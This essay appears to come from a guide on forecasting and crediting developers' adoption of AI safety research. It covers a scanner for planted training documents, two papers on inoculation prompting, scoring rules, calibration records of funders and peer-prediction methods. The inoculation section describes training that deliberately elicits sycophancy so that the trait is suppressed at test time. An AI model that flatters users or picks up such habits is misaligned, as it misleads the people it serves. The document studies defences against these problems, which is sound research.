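Outsiders know less about developers' research than developers know about theirs, so it is hard to count how often developers have an idea independently. Scientists who lost touch with one another provide some evidence about how often separate groups have the same ideas. When the First World War cut off the exchange of journals, work on the two sides became less similar each year, so scientists were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel. Around 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem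 that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. Evidently, a research community can go decades without anyone in it having an idea that was within their reach.

Merton's own later work also argues against assuming that someone else will always have the idea. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) points out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. If funders support only one team because they think duplication is wasteful, the discovery may no longer be inevitable. The 35% for the scanner therefore depends on others continuing to work on planted documents. If every funder expects another to pay for the work, the true figure could be close to zero.

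Merton adds that a second discoverer can still be useful, because scientists often overlook a new idea until somebody finds it again, and because an independent result helps confirm it. An engineer at A who thought of a scanner last year and couldn't persuade her manager may succeed once an outside team publishes the same idea with test results. The research would then have led to the adoption even though someone at A already had the idea.

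### Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*

AI safety researchers have published at least one close pair of this kind. In October 2025, two papers described nearly the same training method under the same name: *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* and *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (Wichers et al.).

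Both papers address training that would teach a model an unwanted habit along with a useful skill. For example, the people who rate a model's answers may reward sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness. The researchers include an instruction to behave in the unwanted way in the training examples, and leave it out when they use the model. Because the instruction already produces the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way in general.

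The known dates are close together:

- **October 2025:** both papers appear. Wichers and colleagues also mention concurrent work by a third group, Chen and colleagues, which they say their mathematical account of the method could cover.
- **June 2026:** *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a follow-up study, cites Wichers and colleagues for one of their findings.

A month is probably too short to read a paper, run a similar set of experiments and write them up, so neither team is likely to have started from the other's published paper. But two teams are very unlikely to choose the same unusual name by chance. They may have been in contact or taken the name from a common source, so the dates alone don't prove they had the idea independently.

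If a developer began using the method in 2026, it would be hard to say which paper deserved the credit. Suppose the chance of use would have been 10% with neither paper, 40% with either one alone and 45% with both. Each paper adds 5 percentage points if the other exists, but together they add 35. A funder deciding whether to support one team when the other will publish anyway should use 5 points, while a funder choosing between supporting both teams and supporting neither should use 35. Splitting the 35 points equally would give each team 17.5, which may be a fair way to share credit but is the wrong figure for either decision.

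### Evidence for who deserves credit

The panel that settles the scanner question could also judge whether a developer drew on the team's research. The panel would have five main kinds of evidence, each of which could lead it to miss real influence or see influence where there was none.

| Evidence | How it misses a real debt | How it suggests a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A's system card describes the check in one sentence and cites nothing. | A builds its own tool and later cites the paper as related work. |
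| Shared code | A's engineers rewrite the method from the paper. | A and the team took the same code from a public library. |
| Dates | A heard about the method at a talk before the paper appeared. | A started work after publication without having seen the paper. |
| Staff moves | The idea reached A through a conversation, and nobody changed jobs. | A hired a member of the team because it was already building a scanner. |
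| Testimony from the adopter | An engineer forgets where she heard the idea, or the company prefers to say that it developed the tool itself. | An engineer credits the team out of politeness. |

Researchers have long complained of others using their work without credit. Merton quotes the surgeon William Halsted, who said he had shown a colleague in Vienna, Wölfler, how to use cocaine as an anaesthetic. Wölfler had declared it useless in surgery, but soon published an enthusiastic newspaper article that didn't mention Halsted. This is Halsted's own account, though, and a panel should be as careful with the researchers' testimony as with the adopter's. Merton found that scientists whose biographers described them as indifferent to priority, as Halsted's did, had often fought over it.

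Crediting a method without using it is probably more common in developers' publications, since adding a citation takes so little effort. The panel should therefore confirm that a developer uses the method before considering where the idea came from.

Small details can be better evidence that a developer drew on a paper than the general idea is. Wichers and colleagues reported that an instruction works better in training if it strongly produces the unwanted behaviour beforehand. *Inoculation Adapters* found that its instructions often failed to do this, so it generated ten rewordings of one and kept the best, which told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". A developer that tests its instructions in the same way is more likely to have drawn on Wichers and colleagues than one that only uses an instruction. This is still weak evidence, because testing an instruction first is an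 obvious step. An arbitrary setting or a mistake copied from Wichers and colleagues' code would be much stronger evidence.

The team's location also matters. *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry* (Bikard and Marx) compared papers that reported the same discovery from different places, and found that company inventors tend to overlook academic work done outside their field's centres of commercial research. Bikard's thesis compared 39 discoveries that a university and a firm had both made, and found that the firms' versions had more influence on later technology. If a company and a distant university both publish a scanner, A's engineers are more likely to have learned about it from the company.

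The panel can combine the evidence with likelihood ratios, as the team did with its interviews. In the table of possible outcomes, the odds that a scanner in use came from the research are 25 to 15, or 1.67. Suppose 60% of developers who drew on the paper would fail to cite it, compared with 90% of those who didn't. The lack of a citation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 and lowers the odds to 1.11, a probability of 53%. Suppose the panel also learns that A's engineers asked for the team's code before building their tool. If they were five times as likely to do this if they drew on the research, the probability rises to 85%. If instead nobody asked for the code, and an engineer says that A developed the tool itself, the panel might settle on 30%.

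### How to score a forecast of credit

One approach is to replace yes and no with several categories. The scanner forecast could give 25% to use drawn from the research, 15% to independent use of the same method, 10% to a different check only, and 50% to no known check. The Brier score is then the sum of the squared errors over all four categories. If the panel decides that a developer drew on the research, the score is

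(0.25 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.50² = 0.845

If no check comes to light, the score is 0.345. These scores run from 0 to 2, so they aren't comparable with ordinary Brier scores. The question also needs a category for use whose source the panel can't determine, or the panel would have to guess or annul it.

The panel could instead give a probability that the use came from the research, and the team could treat that probability as a fractional outcome. Suppose a forecaster gave a 15% chance to use drawn from the research, a developer used the method, and the panel put the probability that it drew on the research at 30%. The score is the average of the scores for a yes and a no, weighted by the panel's figure:

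0.30 × (0.15 − 1)² + 0.70 × (0.15 − 0)² = 0.2325

A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, the best possible score for this outcome. No forecast can score 0 here, because the panel is uncertain. If no developer uses the method, the outcome is 0, and the 15% forecast scores 0.0225.

In a third design, the forecaster gives two forecasts, the chance that a developer uses the method (40%) and the chance that any use came from the research (25/40, or 62.5%). The team scores the first forecast in every case and the second only if a developer uses the method. If the forecasts are too high, separate scores can show whether the forecaster overrated interest in the method or the research's influence, which a single forecast of 25% can't. But most methods never reach a released model, so it may take years to collect a useful number of scores on the second forecast.

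A scoring rule is called proper if it rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does. All three designs are proper for predicting what the panel will announce. The separate forecast of the source often goes unscored, but it remains proper because the forecaster's answer doesn't affect whether a developer uses the method.

Predicting the panel is the same as predicting the truth only if the panel is accurate. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of use and a 25% chance of use drawn from the research. She expects the evidence to be thin, and knows that this panel says 50% whenever it is. She therefore expects an average outcome of 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%, so she'll get a better fractional score by reporting 20% than 25%. The team can reduce this problem by testing the panel on past cases whose origin the team knows, with the decisive evidence removed. It should also hide the forecasts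 from the panel, which may otherwise drift towards them.

Other schemes that look fair aren't proper at all. Suppose a funder wants independent inventions to count for less, so it multiplies the score for each use by the panel's probability that the use came from the research, but scores every case of non-use in full. If the chance of use is 40% and the panel always says 50%, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting

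(0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60) = 25%

That differs from both the 40% chance of use and the 20% that the panel would attribute to the research on average.

None of these designs scores the estimate that the research makes a 15-point difference. Even if A's engineers say they built the scanner from the paper, they can't be certain what they would have built without it.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

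A randomised experiment can directly measure how much difference research makes, because organisations that don't receive the research show what happens without it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran one with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention in 2016. They randomly invited 881 of the mayors, but not the other 937, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such reminders.

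In the group without invitations, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used the policy. Attending the session raised use by 10.3 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than the rest, so comparing attendees with everyone else would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all invited mayors with all uninvited ones, then adjusted for attendance.

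If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used letters at the same rate as the uninvited group, about 42% of them used letters after the session, but only a quarter of those users did so because of it. Counting every user as a success would overstate the session's effect fourfold.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 0 to 21 points, but other results make a real effect more plausible. Tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to exaggerate, reported almost the same increase. Both groups also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked, and the session had no effect on the use of an unrelated purchasing system. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data, they estimated a larger effect in cities that already sent some communication to taxpayers, which fits their finding about existing messages. They note that another model could also explain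 this difference.

The experiment measured the effect of telling mayors about existing research. Mayors without an invitation could still learn about reminder letters elsewhere, so the 10 points don't measure the effect of the original studies. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. The letters were cheap and easy to send, so the effect may be smaller for more demanding policies.

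### Why three developers are too few

The scanner team could choose one of the three developers at random and brief its data team, leaving the other two to find the paper for themselves. The strongest evidence that the briefing worked would be if only the briefed developer used the scanner. But if exactly one developer was going to use it anyway, there is a one in three chance that the team would have briefed that one. An experiment would need about 170 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 35% to 50%, but only twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments on frontier safety frameworks.

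Engineers at B could also hear about the briefing from friends at A, or read the same paper the next day. Once the team has published the method, it can't withhold it from anyone, so the experiment would measure only the effect of the briefing. An experiment that chose at random which methods to brief developers on, like the interview experiment suggested earlier, would need hundreds of methods to detect a 15-point change in use. It would need far fewer to detect a large effect on an early stage of adoption. For example, if a developer requested the code for 20% of methods without a briefing and 60% with one, about 20 methods in each group would be enough.

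For a single method, the best substitute for a control group is a record of what each developer was doing beforehand. Before the team publishes on 1 March 2027, it could ask A, B and C to give the panel a confidential statement of whether they have, are building or plan to build any check for planted documents. These statements would help the panel judge where a tool came from, and they would be much harder to change later than an engineer's memory in 2029. They wouldn't show exactly what would have happened without the paper, because the request might give the developers the idea and companies often drop their plans.

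The statements could also change the panel's estimate of how much difference publication makes. Suppose one developer reports that it is already building a check. The panel might then put the chance that somebody uses one at 65% with publication and 60% without. If all three developers report that they have no plans, the figures might be 38% and 15%. In this example, a developer's existing work makes a "yes" much more likely but reduces the difference publication makes from 23 percentage points to 5.

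## Checking calibration afterwards

The panel's announcement in September 2029 will give the scanner team only one outcome, which isn't enough to judge whether its 18% estimate was well calibrated. A funder with dozens of projects can better check its calibration.

### What to record at the time

People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, so a forecaster has to write the forecast down the day they make it. The entry should contain the exact question, including the stage of adoption and the deadline, as well as the probability, the main reasons, the sources and the date. The recorded reasons help the forecaster decide what to correct if the forecast was wrong, since a developer that ignored the method calls for a different correction from one that tried it and found it too slow.

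If the forecaster changes her mind, she should add a new dated entry and keep the old one unchanged. The scanner team started from a base rate of 15%, reached 18% after the expert panel, and might reach 40% after hearing of a trial. The team should decide in advance which figure counts towards its record, or it will be tempted to choose whichever proved most accurate.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder whose causes include risks from advanced AI, has staff enter predictions in a table when they propose a grant, with columns for the probability, event, date, eventual result and comments. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 57 had no end date, so they could never be judged false. Staff had set aside another 115 because they were impossible or too laborious to assess, or because the grant was not made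 or some other condition was not met. When Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to check older forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, he found that many were too vague to judge.

To check calibration, the funder groups forecasts with similar probabilities, usually in bands of ten percentage points, and compares each group's average forecast with the share that came true. If a group contains forecasts of 11%, 12% and 13%, the funder should compare that share with 12% rather than 15%, the middle of the band. It should also check forecasts of trials separately from forecasts of use on a released model, since a forecaster may be good at only one of them.

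### Splitting the Brier score

Once the forecasts are in groups, the mean Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the adoption rate in each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's adoption rate and the overall rate, and it lowers the score. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus itself, which is the score someone would get by always stating the overall rate. Both averages give larger groups more weight, and the split is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same.

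Suppose a forecaster has made ten forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The overall adoption rate is 30%, so the three parts are:

calibration error: ½ × (0.20 − 0.20)² + ½ × (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.02

discrimination: ½ × (0.20 − 0.30)² + ½ × (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01

base-rate uncertainty: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

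Her Brier score is 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. Always saying 30% would have scored 0.21, so she did slightly worse than the base rate even though she could tell the more promising outputs from the others. If she had said 40% instead of 60%, she would have scored 0.20, which is better than the base rate.

But nobody knew in advance that the rate would be 30%, so the fair comparison is with a base rate that somebody could have written down beforehand. A forecaster who had taken a base rate of 15% from past cases and applied it to all ten outputs would have scored about 0.23. Discrimination needs a separate check, because a forecaster can get the overall rate nearly right and still rank the outputs badly, as the experts did in the city trials.

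### What two funders found

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had scored 743 of its predictions as true or false, with a mean Brier score of 0.217. Prieto breaks this score down in slides for a workshop that June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), as 0.004 for calibration error, minus 0.037 for resolution, plus 0.250 for uncertainty. The uncertainty term is 0.250 because about half the events happened. Always predicting 50% would also have scored 0.25.

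| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The funder was well calibrated except when it was nearly certain, but its discrimination was 0.037, far below the maximum of 0.25. Prieto reports Muehlhauser's explanation that people can become well calibrated through reflection and training, whereas discrimination requires research into each project. Staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes. Long-range predictions were no less accurate than the rest, possibly because staff avoided long-range questions that looked hard.

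The record probably makes the funder look better calibrated than it is. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could have interpreted doubtful cases favourably. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because the grant was still active, and these may have turned out differently. Most of Prieto's examples concern what grantees would do with the money, such as hiring staff or opening offices. A grantee has far more reason to do those things than developer A has to use an outsider's scanner.

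A funder that forecasts adoption will probably get a lower Brier score than Open Philanthropy's 0.217 without being any more skilful. If developers adopt 15% of outputs, a funder that always forecasts 15% will score 0.13. It is more useful to compare the funder's score with that baseline. Open Philanthropy's score was 13% better than the equivalent baseline for its own forecasts.

GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, reports similar results in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). It had outcomes for 198 of the 660 forecasts its researchers made from 2021 to 2023. Their forecasts were slightly too high for likely events and slightly too low for unlikely ones. In the 10–20% band, the average forecast was 17%, but 25% of the events happened. Most forecasts of adoption in a released model would fall in the low bands, where neither funder was too optimistic, which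 is some reason not to apply the NeurIPS survey's heavy discount to a funder's own estimates. However, GiveWell found that it and its grantees often underestimated how long things would take.

### How little a short record proves

In the ten-forecast example, the groups of five are too small to show that the forecaster's 60% was too high. With groups that size, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average calibration error of 0.04 by chance, twice hers. Even Open Philanthropy's 0.004 is partly due to chance, since perfect calibration would still have produced about 0.002 with that many predictions in ten bands.

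If a forecaster gives each of twenty research outputs a 20% chance of adoption, four should be adopted on average. If the forecasts are well calibrated and the outcomes independent, the number adopted will be between 1 and 7 about 96% of the time, so a result in that range is compatible with good calibration. But if the true chance were 35%, the number would still fall in that range 60% of the time, so twenty outcomes would usually not reveal an error that large.

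The number of forecasts needed to tell a true rate of 35% from a stated 20% is

((1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65)) / (0.35 − 0.20))² ≈ 62

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly judging a calibrated forecaster to be miscalibrated to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error if it exists. A funder that makes ten such forecasts a year would need six years to collect them and two more for the last ones to resolve. Smaller errors take far longer to detect; telling 25% from 20%, for example, requires more than 500 forecasts.

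It takes fewer outcomes to detect large errors in forecasts near certainty. Open Philanthropy's staff rated eight events above 90% likely, and only five happened. By the method Prieto uses for his error bars, the true rate for such predictions is probably between 34% and 83%, below what the staff forecast. Eight outcomes were enough to show the error because well-calibrated forecasts above 90% hardly ever fail three times in eight.

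### When one decision settles twenty questions

All these figures assume that outcomes are independent, but outcomes for the same developer rarely are. If A decides to save computing power by adding no steps to its data processing, it won't adopt any method that needs a new one. A new head of safety who likes outside research could instead lead A to adopt several methods.

Suppose there is an even chance that A will refuse all outside methods for the next two years, and that otherwise it will adopt 40% of them. A forecaster who gives each of 20 methods a 20% chance is exactly right. But half the time A will adopt none, and the rest of the time about eight. The total will fall outside the range from 1 to 7 almost 80% of the time, and the forecaster will then look badly calibrated.

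A standard approximation shows how much information such a record holds:

effective number = forecasts / (1 + (forecasts per developer − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between any two outcomes in the example is 0.25, so the 20 forecasts give only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. Asking 20 questions about each of A, B and C gives 60 forecasts, equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Adding more questions hardly helps, because with this correlation the forecasts about one developer can't be equivalent to more than 4 independent ones. To reach the equivalent of 62, the funder would need at least 16 developers, which is most of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitment, and even 16 would be enough only if the developers don't influence one another.

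A funder can learn more from the same effort by spreading its questions across developers, governments and years. It should also report results by developer, so readers can see whether one company's policy change explains most of the misses.

### Open, late and hidden outcomes

A question can settle as "yes" on the day a developer announces adoption, but it can settle as "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a funder makes 50 forecasts of 20% with a deadline in two years. After one year, five outputs may have been adopted, and all the questions settled so far will have settled as "yes". The funder should therefore wait until the deadline has passed for a whole batch before calculating its calibration.

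Long-range questions can take decades to settle. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025 only 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall on those 38, which were all near-term questions.

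If A first uses the scanner on a released model in month 26, the question with a 24-month deadline settles as no and should stay that way. But a forecaster who expected slow adoption was closer to the truth than one who expected none, and a single deadline can't distinguish them. Forecasters can instead give a time curve, which is a probability of adoption by each of several dates. The curve's score is the average of the Brier scores for those dates.

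| | By month 12 | By month 24 | By month 36 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | No | No | Yes | |
| Forecaster who expected slow adoption | 5% | 15% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Forecaster who expected little adoption | 5% | 15% | 18% | 0.23 |

Both would have scored 0.02 on the 24-month question alone. The three dates still count as one outcome in the funder's record because they all depend on the same decision.

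Accurate forecasts look too optimistic when some adoptions stay secret. Suppose 60% of adoptions are disclosed and 2% of non-adoptions are mistakenly recorded as adoptions. If outputs given a 20% chance are in fact adopted 20% of the time, only about 14% will be recorded as adopted. A forecaster who takes the recorded rate as the true one will wrongly cut her future estimates by about a third.

A surrogate scoring rule, described in *Replication Markets* (2020), corrects individual scores for this. It needs the two error rates of the public evidence and combines the Brier scores the forecast would earn from a true yes and a true no:

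score if settled yes = ((1 − *f*) × yes score − (1 − *d*) × no score) / (*d* − *f*)

score if settled no = (*d* × no score − *f* × yes score) / (*d* − *f*)

Here *d* is the disclosure rate and *f* the false-positive rate. A forecast of 20% would normally score 0.64 if the question settles as yes and 0.04 if it settles as no. With the rates above, those scores become 1.05 and 0.02. The higher score for a yes makes up for the adoptions that nobody hears about, and over many questions the average equals the Brier score that the true outcomes would have given.

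That guarantee fails if the funder assumes the wrong disclosure rate. If the funder assumes 60% and the real rate is 30%, forecasters will get the best scores by saying 10% for outputs that have a 20% chance of adoption. Since nobody has measured developers' disclosure rates, the funder should calculate the scores with several plausible rates and distrust any ranking of forecasters that depends on which rate is used.

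### Substitutes for an answer

Some questions will never be resolved, including how much difference the research makes. One substitute is to score forecasts of early milestones that can be checked soon, such as whether A requests the code or runs a trial within a year. But a forecaster may predict trials very well and still know nothing about what managers do after a trial. Early milestones are most useful when the funder has some finished cases in which it can compare them with what happened later.

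A funder can also check a random sample of forecasts. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that an ordinary scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only a chance that anyone will check the answer. If developers agree to reveal five outcomes in confidence, a funder with 40 forecasts can choose the five at random after the forecasts are made. Forecasters who don't know which five it will choose have a reason to be honest about all 40. However, five outcomes are too few to measure anyone's calibration, and developers may agree to reveal only the outcomes they like.

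Reciprocal scoring doesn't require outcomes. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and scores each person by how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work carefully and report what they find, her best guess at their median is usually the same as her best guess at the truth.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One was told that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the real outcomes, another that prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third that winners would be drawn by lot. On the main measure of accuracy,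 where lower is better and the lottery group's mean is 0, the median scores were −0.53 for real outcomes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, which used participants' full forecast ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on real outcomes.

Lehmann objects that this didn't test the method as designed. The participants were predicting the answers of a panel they probably considered much better than themselves, so aiming for the truth was an obvious strategy. Two groups of equal skill might settle for an easier strategy. For example, if everyone on the scanner question expects the other group to repeat the published 15% base rate, everyone can answer 15% without doing any work.

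Private information is the greater problem in forecasting developers' decisions. An engineer who knows that A has approved the scanner may believe there is a 90% chance it will be used, but she scores best by saying 18% if that is what the other group will say. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large groups help when the fact is in an obscure article, but public forecasters have almost no chance of finding a company secret.

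Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to questions where nobody has inside knowledge and no outcome will ever exist. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The researchers asked about the effect of adopting each policy immediately, so that forecasters wouldn't treat adoption as a sign that the pandemic was getting worse. A funder could likewise have two groups predict each other's estimates of how likely developers are to use any check for planted documents, with and without the research team's paper. The COVID-19 teams gave fairly similar estimates, but agreement between teams that read the same sources doesn't prove they were right.

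In peer-prediction methods, the organiser also scores people against one another's answers, but tries to prevent them from simply guessing the majority view. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) proposed in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer. She scores well if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

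score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose engineers at several developers say in confidence whether their company checks for planted documents, and also predict what share will say yes. The average prediction is 15%, but 30% say yes. Each engineer who said yes then scores ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69, and each who said no scores ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19. They also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. An engineer whose company runs such a check will tend to think that checks are more common than other people realise, so she can expect to score higher by truthfully answering yes, even if she is in a minority.

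The theory holds only if an engineer expects everyone else to be honest, and it doesn't account for a company telling her to say nothing. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind, found little evidence that they make people more truthful, and concluded that nobody should rely on them yet. Most are too complicated to explain to respondents. Interviewing an engineer about what she has seen is much simpler than asking her to trust a logarithmic scoring formula.

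### A dispute about what a number meant

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In the LEAP survey, panel members predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for recent AI progress. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the "rapid" scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in its first announcement that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of that scenario.

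In November 2025, readers on an online forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two experts can predict the same share even if they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. Suppose both expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. One gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects 4% of the panel to choose "rapid" otherwise. The other gives it a 5% chance but expects 20% to choose "rapid" otherwise. Both should then predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid".

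The institute accepted the point and changed its report. By 25 November it had also changed the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the objection had no large effect on its results. Even after the correction, readers can't tell what each respondent meant. At least one superforecaster said that he had misread the question, and others may have given the probability of the scenario itself.

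Forecasters could likewise confuse the chance that a developer uses the scanner with the chance that the panel announces a yes, so the team should ask about each in a separate question.

### Learning from a small record

Suppose a forecaster has given 20 outputs a 20% chance each and developers have adopted seven. It would be an overreaction to replace 20% with 35% from now on, since chance could easily produce this result, but it would be wasteful to ignore it. The formula that combined a broad base rate with a few close cases works here too, with her stated probability in place of the broad rate:

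corrected probability = (weight × stated probability + adoptions) / (weight + number of forecasts)

With a weight of 40, her next 20% forecast becomes (8 + 7) / (40 + 20), or 25%. If she had made 62 forecasts and developers had adopted 22, about the same share, the adjusted forecast would be 29%. If her 20 forecasts all concerned one developer and counted as only 3.5 independent ones, it would be 21%.

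The weight should be high if forecasters' stated probabilities are usually close to the real rates. Open Philanthropy's calibration error of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points, which gives a weight of roughly 40 for forecasts of 20%. Part of that gap was chance, which is a reason to raise the weight, but Prieto notes that individual staff differed a good deal in calibration, which is a reason to lower it. A weight of 15 would give 29% instead of 25%, so the correction is only approximate.

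GiveWell's reviews of past grants show why a single surprise justifies only a small correction to later estimates. In a June 2026 webinar, summarised in *Looking Back to Give Better*, its staff described a vaccination programme that was about twice as cost-effective as they had predicted and a water programme with about a third as many users as they had expected. Doubling every estimate after the first result would have made the second error worse. Programme director Alex Cohen says in the webinar transcript that his main lesson from the vaccination result was that such estimates are "pretty noisy".

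Another grant paid for advice to Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. The share of clinics that stocked the recommended drug rose from about 48% to 90%, and the government took over paying for it. A forecast that government uptake was likely would have scored well. But the government was already working towards these changes, so GiveWell is less confident about how much its grant contributed.

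Checks of past results can be wrong too, so a forecaster who adjusts her estimates as soon as a result comes in may be adjusting to a mistake. For example, GiveWell found an error in its analysis of the vaccination programme 12 days after publishing it, and corrected the page, as it explains in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*.

The reasons she recorded with her estimates can lead to a better correction than any formula. If four of the seven adopted methods fitted a filter the developer already ran, and she had given that little thought, she should raise her estimates for methods of that kind and leave her other estimates unchanged. With so few cases, the pattern may be due to chance, so she should write it down as a prediction and test it on the next batch. She should also keep recording her uncorrected estimates next to the corrected ones, so that she can tell whether the correction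 helped and avoid applying it twice.
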